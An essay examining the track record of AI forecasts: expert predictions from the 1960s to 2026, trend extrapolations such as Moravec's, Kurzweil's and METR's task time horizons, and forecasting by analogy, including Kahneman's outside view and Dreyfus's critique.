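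Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep an advantage in several kinds of job, including some manual work and face-to-face services. His doubt may be overstated, because Simon was writing about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work at which machines beat them by least, even if machines are better at everything. Simon made no exceptions to his claim about what machines would be able to do.

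I. J. Good attached error bars to his guess, which was unusual. In 1959 he thought a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that would set off an explosion of scientific progress, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his date had moved sixteen years later. This revision was in the right direction, but the new range was still too early.

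Minsky may never have made his most famous forecast. In 1970 Brad Darrach's article in *Life* quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. The article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes the robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981. Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

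These men also weren't typical of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near it, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. About three quarters therefore expected them after 1992. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Even so, judging the period's expert intuition by its famous quotations means judging it by the boldest people in the field.

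By the mid-1970s most researchers had become more cautious. This feedback had taken more than fifteen years to arrive, and they learned from it only that the problem was harder than they had thought.

### Experts against superforecasters

Researchers now ask experts precise questions with nearer dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts on the subjects and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants could use trends or models, so the results don't isolate intuition, but each still had to judge what number to give.

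By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
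| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row alone is weak evidence, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If the four results were independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of getting all of them. The results aren't independent, because better models raise every score, but the experts still forecast poorly, and the superforecasters did much worse.

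The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so the participants weren't simply doubtful about new technology. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Grove found something similar with clinicians. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both favour simple rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

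### Forecasts that ran late

The Forecasting Research Institute began a standing panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. A reader commented that the model had solved five problems out of 15, so one problem more or less would move the score by almost seven points.

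The panel also forecast the task time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a set success rate. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best system's horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best system's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

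Experts' largest recent errors are in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*), about 28 years before the median date.

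The panel's forecast on the same subject also looks bad, partly because of the question's wording. Experts gave a median probability of 20.4% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only after the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. He gave a probability of 2% for 2027 for that reason, and 40% for 2030.

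Mayland based the 40% mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide with little information whether to trust Hassabis, and Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts. Hassabis was about right on the timing, though a different company solved the problem.

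Armstrong and colleagues used another problem, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight, asking how anyone would predict when somebody would prove it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, on 20 November 2026, and that independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026, because many of them don't keep their entries current.

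### Why the errors changed direction

Some of this lateness comes from scoring forecasts before their dates have passed, which also distorts the record on open Metaculus questions. A forecast of 2054 counts as too late if the event has already happened, but nobody can tell whether it was too early until 2054 has passed.

Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem, and their results are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (88% against 80.9%), and too pessimistic about Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI,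 Anthropic and xAI, which they forecast at $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. Most of these forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they are a poor guide to what the wider field expected.

Todd, who took part in the expert panel, gives the 2024 speed-up in AI progress as a reason for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Test scores gave him plenty of feedback, but for a while progress lacked the regularity that Kahneman and Klein also require. He believes his forecasts improved after he corrected for this at the end of 2025, though this is his own assessment.

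Todd found the opposite error among the heads of AI companies, who were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. They see systems before release and also have products to sell, so it's hard to say how much of their relative success comes from judgement.

Simon and Good predicted human-level AI decades too early, while the researchers surveyed in 2024 predicted an important mathematical result decades too late, so no fixed correction would have improved both forecasts. A reader who had learned from the 1960s to add twenty years to every expert's date would have moved the survey's date from 2054 to 2074, making it even less accurate.

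### Less reliable than many predictions, but still informative

AI Impacts argued in 2015 that people had drawn too strong a conclusion from experts' poor record. Experts predict some things well, including chemical reactions, astronomical events and the existence of the Higgs boson. Their dates for human-level AI differ by a century or so, so many of them must be badly wrong. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2100, at least one is off by 35 years or more. But the dates together may still contain information that no single date does. AI Impacts guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

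The results of an earlier scored contest roughly fit this guess. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports an average score of 0.701, where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. Still, about 70% of the AI forecasts beat a forecast based on no knowledge. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

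AI Impacts was less successful in predicting the direction of the errors. It expected experts' predicted dates for human-level AI to be too early, perhaps by decades, partly because optimists are more likely to enter the field. But in most of the recent misses on benchmarks and in mathematics, progress came sooner than experts predicted. These misses make it risky to assume that experts' dates are too early, though they don't refute AI Impacts, since a system can prove theorems and still be unable to do most jobs.

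Short-range scores also don't identify the expert whose long-range date is best. Armstrong and colleagues list a good track record as one objective reason to prefer one expert to another. But in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters predicted 2025 about equally well whether they expected machines to outperform all human workers by 2030 or only later.

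## How does extending a trend produce a date, and how have such dates held up?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. The rule only had to predict the future value of something people already measure. A forecaster who uses a trend to predict the year of human-level AI must also decide what value would be enough for human-level AI.

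### From a curve to a year

A forecaster starts by choosing a measure that has been rising, such as the number of operations per second that a $1,000 computer can do. She fits a curve to the past values, usually an exponential one, which doubles at regular intervals. She then chooses a threshold, the value at which she expects the event to happen, and solves for the date:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

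The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the present value. Suppose computers now do 10¹² operations per second, the threshold is 10¹⁶, and speed doubles every 1.5 years. The threshold is 10,000 times the present value, or 13.3 doublings away, so computers would reach it in about 20 years. A threshold 100 times higher would add 6.6 doublings, or about ten years.

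Even an enormous error in the threshold therefore shifts the date by only a moderate number of years, and by fewer when the trend is fast. With a doubling time of four months, the same hundredfold error shifts it by only a little over two years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait. If speed doubles every two years instead of every 1.5, the 20-year wait becomes nearly 27 years.

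The date depends on two premises, that the trend will continue and that reaching the threshold is enough to produce the predicted AI. Anyone can check the first premise each year by adding a point to the graph, but the second can't be checked until the measure reaches the threshold. For Moore's law, Armstrong and colleagues worry little about the first premise because they can think of few small changes to history that would have broken the law, a check they call a counterfactual resiliency test.

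### Moravec's threshold

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

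The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that edge detection is a fair summary of the retina's work. Moravec had earlier put the threshold at 10¹³, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and expected a supercomputer to reach it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. At a doubling time of 1.5 years, the tenfold difference between his two figures shifts the predicted date by about five years.

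The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second by 2002, well ahead of Moravec's date, and nothing like human-level AI followed. Moravec had already argued in 1998 that nobody would use a rare and expensive machine to imitate one person when people are plentiful, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. That hardware also arrived roughly on time. By 2022, a graphics card costing about $1,600 did about 80 trillion operations per second, close to his figure of 10¹⁴.

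Moravec's forecast looks much better in 2026 than it did in 2012, because machines began to converse and write programs in the decade he named. But the best of them run on many chips in data centres, and companies train them with far more computing power than a single card supplies. He may have got the decade right with the wrong threshold, and a single case can't rule that out.

### Grind and insight

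The threshold premise fails if AI needs new ideas as well as hard work, which Armstrong and Sotala call insight and grind. Armstrong and colleagues observe that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they aren't working on it themselves. They regard Moore's law as perhaps the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to steady growth. The time it takes to find a single missing idea isn't averaged in this way.

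They treat the distinction as a matter of degree and warn that a forecast based on grind is no more accurate than one that allows for insight, unless the forecaster makes a good case that grind will be enough. The plan to scan a human brain and simulate it is one of the few they find convincing on this point. It needs better scanners and faster computers more than it needs a theory of how people think.

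They wrote that predicted dates for AI need much larger error bars if building an AI is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, their example of insight. They date the hypothesis to 1885, but Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

The proof that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 took forecasters by surprise, so the hypothesis is still a good example of something hard to date. It's now a more doubtful example of something that effort alone can't achieve, because a proof of this size looks more like the result of long effort than of sudden insight. It is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change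 Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it passed 250,000 pages.

The 17 million lines may still contain a new idea that nobody has managed to extract. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts can't make sense of the outline Alpöge published. It also notes that the proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the system.

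If computing power can now produce results that used to depend on an insight, trend extrapolation becomes a more reasonable way to predict AI itself, because machines might supply any ideas still missing. This makes the threshold premise more plausible but doesn't show where the threshold is. To predict the date of the Riemann proof from a trend, a forecaster would have needed to know how capable a system had to be to find it, and nobody knew.

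### Scoring Kurzweil's 1999 predictions

Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations are unusually easy to check because he made dozens of specific predictions about 2009, 2019 and later years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports how volunteers scored the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2020, a larger group scored the predictions for 2019 in the same way.

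| | Statements about 2009 | Statements about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | 172 | 105 |
| Assessors | 9 | 34 |
| Individual assessments | 531 | 3,078 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | about 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | about 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | about 65% |

Kurzweil himself counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct. Part of the gap comes from how each side divided the text into statements. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a scorer can record one mistake or four. Scores also varied by assessor. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated only 30% of the 2009 statements true or weakly true, and the software engineer Dan Luu later gave Kurzweil a much lower score.

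The 42% figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Armstrong thinks even 30% is much better than chance, because the statements are specific and most specific statements about the future are false. His readers pointed out that some were nearly certain to come true. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and then, as a separate statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Many of the statements also depend on the same growth in computing power, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would.

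Some of the failures do come from the hardware trend. Kurzweil expected a computer costing $1,000 to do about 10¹² calculations per second in 2009, and graphics cards roughly met that figure. For 2019 he expected 2 × 10¹⁶, his figure for the human brain, from a device costing $4,000 in 1999 money. That required the computing power available per dollar to double about every ten months. Kurzweil thought the doubling time would keep shrinking, under what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, but it didn't shrink enough. Several of the best consumer graphics cards of 2019, bought for the same sum, would have fallen short by a factor of about 250, or about 30 if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. At a doubling time of 1.5 years, his 2019 prediction was between seven and twelve years early.

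More of the failures seem to come from guesses about what people would build with the hardware and whether anyone would want it. Trends in chip speed don't show what people will want. The 34 groups of scores can't all be sorted neatly by cause, but the clearest misses are five predictions about virtual presence or touch, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images. These were the only 2019 statements on which the assessors agreed unanimously, and they rated all five false.

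Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for about a decade, but people preferred to meet in person.

Kurzweil's guesses about software did better. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who looked over his predictions for 2019 thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had arrived just in time. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted these by extending the performance of 1999's translation and speech programs. Extending the growth of computing power and assuming software would improve with it worked better here than extending the software trend itself.

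Kurzweil's most successful extrapolation was about chess. In the 1980s he noticed that chess computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players stayed about level, and he calculated that computers would overtake them in 1998. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The threshold was hard to dispute because ratings put people and machines on the same scale, so he didn't have to guess how many operations per second a computer would need to match a world champion.

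### The task time horizon

METR's task time horizon is meant to do for AI in general what ratings did for chess. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it in March 2025. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the tasks to AI systems released since 2019. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks and is a poor guide to how long the system works, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people.

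Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the researchers said growth might have sped up in 2024. In The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, recalls that nobody there had expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

METR also chose a threshold, tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. That is 200 times the starting horizon of 50 minutes, or 7.6 doublings, so a seven-month doubling time gives late 2029. In METR (2026), the METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives the date as 2030 and ranks this extrapolation and the slope as the most important numbers in the work, ahead of any single model's horizon.

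Horizons have since grown much faster than the headline trend. The table starts both doubling times from 50 minutes in March 2025.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 hours | 5.6 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 6 hours | 27 hours | about a work week |

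The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, which calls it noisy. The last estimate comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that update's result as a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and that pace continues, horizons will reach a month in mid-2027, more than two years before the original date.

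The growth was still exponential, as the researchers had assumed, but their doubling time was wrong by a factor of about two. A forecast based on only the most recent models in the 2025 data would have been much more accurate, but *METR Time Horizons* based its suggestion of a speed-up on only six data points. The formula doesn't determine how long a period to fit. A slope fitted to a long period is stable but may be out of date, while one fitted to a short period is current but may reflect noise.

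### Disputes over the fit

METR could hardly measure the fastest part of this growth while it was happening. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model mostly fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that "extremely noisy" was meant literally, and Understanding AI concluded that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In March, correcting a modelling mistake cut METR's horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

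Critics had found similar problems with shorter tasks. Through much of 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar tasks, even by accident. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people drawn from its peers.

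Most of these objections affect the horizons more than the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that would shift the trend line without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes a predicted date by about four months.

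Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. Kwa notes that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, not measured ones. If METR overestimates long tasks more than short ones, progress will look faster than it is. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this can't be tested with the public data.

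The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models probably gained a few doublings easily in the 2-to-30-minute range, but this can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already 50 minutes.

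Even perfect measurements of the past would not settle which curve to extend. METR tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the later data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Kwa sees a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since a machine that could do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon. He adds that one model built on the trend gives dates from 2028 to 2050, depending on how this happens.

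Nobody has agreed on a threshold, whether infinite or a round number like a month. The tasks are also mostly software problems that a computer can mark. On tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. If those horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would lag by only about two years. Tasks that nobody knows how to mark automatically are a harder problem. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No trend line yet covers that kind of work, so we can't extend one to predict when machines will do it well.

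### A trend that changed pace

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, when the model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

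If a trend is a straight line, the time left to reach a given level is the remaining distance divided by the yearly change. Suppose someone had decided that a further fall of 0.3 would be enough for some milestone. The old slope gives nearly 14 years, and the new one gives less than two. A forecaster working in January 2026 would have had three years of consistent data, with nothing in them to show that the fall was about to speed up.

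Whether to extend the new slope depends on why it changed. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the line steepened because OpenAI was clearing a backlog of research after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the slope should ease once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research that produces their successors, the line could stay steep or get steeper. About nine months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

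Measurement may also have contributed to the break. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into units.

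Loss would have been a poor guide to AI progress even before the break. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while task horizons grew many times over. The improvement came mostly from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also warns that loss doesn't reflect this later training.

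The mismatch has now reversed, with loss breaking its trend while two capability indices have stayed on theirs. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, so better prediction of the next word needn't bring an equal gain in finished work. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

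Trends in capability indices have also changed pace. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, though one of its four measures showed no change. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), split the record by company and found that the pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. A graph of the best model at each date switches from one company's models to the other's, so readers can easily see two accelerations in a row and expect a third. But if both companies adopted the same training method at different times, each has sped up only once, and the two accelerations are no basis for predicting a third.

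## Does comparing AI with other cases give better predictions?

Nobody has built human-level AI, so a forecaster has no record of it from which to extend a trend. With analogy, she can instead use the record of a reference class, a set of past cases that she thinks AI resembles. If she groups AI with technologies that took half a century to go from first experiments to common use, she will expect AI to take about as long.

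### The case for the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take to finish. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished the book eight years later, but the ministry had lost interest by then, and no school ever used it.

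A few minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the history but hadn't connected it with his own project. Kahneman calls this the inside view, in which people predict from the plan and the progress so far. The team had written two chapters and assumed the others would go at the same speed. Nobody could have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed, but other teams' finishing times already included delays from unforeseen troubles of their own. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that this mistake is general, and that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

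Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't offer the textbook as proof. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster should then adjust for what is special about the case. Fox could easily choose a proper class because he knew several teams that had done the same job.

### Experiments with structured analogies

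People often stop at one convenient comparison. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, its officials relied on the example of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar site. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use this case to argue that analogies need a procedure. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, and not the Stuart Armstrong who analysed the AI database.)

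In their procedure, each expert lists as many similar cases as she can, rates the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator then makes the forecast by a fixed rule, which in their study was to take the outcome of the highest-rated case.

Green and Armstrong tested forecasting by analogy on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

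| How they got the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Experts' own judgement after listing analogies | 94 | 42% |
| Fixed rule applied to the experts' analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Fixed rule, expert had one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Fixed rule, expert had two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Fixed rule, two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

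The rule beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. It would also have done better in the 22 cases where an expert listed analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Specialists with five or more years of experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

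The gain may be smaller than it looks. Experts who can recall several similar disputes from their own lives probably know more about disputes in general, so their 60% accuracy may owe as much to knowledge as to the method. When experts were asked for analogies but gave none, Green and Armstrong counted their 44 forecasts as unaided judgement. Among everyone asked for analogies, about 42% of forecasts were right, compared with about a third among those not asked. Chance could easily produce that gap in samples of this size.

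Later evidence is less favourable. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, found that structured analogies improved accuracy over unaided judgement by an average of 5.1%. So analogies probably help a little in forecasting conflicts, where there are many precedents and few possible outcomes, but forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage.

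### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, used analogy to argue that AI was going nowhere. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, reviewed four areas of research and described a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties":

- Games. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a reduced board. In 1960 a more elaborate program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.
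- Problem solving. In 1957 the same three researchers had a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. By 1962 Newell was admitting that most of the problems of organising such programs were still unsolved.
- Translation. A researcher had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954. Five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, and researchers learned mainly how complicated grammar and meaning are.
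- Pattern recognition. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and read hand-printed letters. In 1957 one researcher expected a machine within two years that would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 another passed on an estimate of five years for a reliable print reader, and by 1965 there was still none.

Pattern recognition fits less well than the others, and Dreyfus concedes that it had no easy early successes.

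Dreyfus thought the successes came from tasks that a machine could do by checking possibilities one at a time. People often avoid that work. A chess player notices an undefended rook without inspecting every piece, and only then starts calculating. Dreyfus took another example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy is looking for his toy box and "the box was in the pen". We know at once that the pen is a playpen, because we know how big toy boxes and fountain pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that nobody could give a computer all the facts of this kind that a reader might need. Dreyfus concluded that people rely on background awareness, a sense of what is essential and a tolerance for ambiguity, and that a digital computer could have none of these.

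Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists. The alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and Dreyfus thought this success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. They failed because chemistry can't change one metal into another. He pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but by working on the nucleus of the atom. He argued that AI researchers were also working at the wrong level, and should stop and study how people think.

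Dreyfus was right about the next few years. In a 1957 talk, Simon had forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both forecasts failed. In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but when he read Dreyfus's report he found its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree, but they think a reader in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt Dreyfus, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts, and the experts who organised the Dartmouth project looked far more reliable.

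Dreyfus went wrong when he inferred a limit from the slowdown. He wrote that the difficulties "suggest the boundary may be near", but he had dropped the "may" by his conclusion. He said that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would need machines that weren't digital. A slowdown is poor evidence for this, because a lack of good methods or fast computers also slows a field down. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe there was none.

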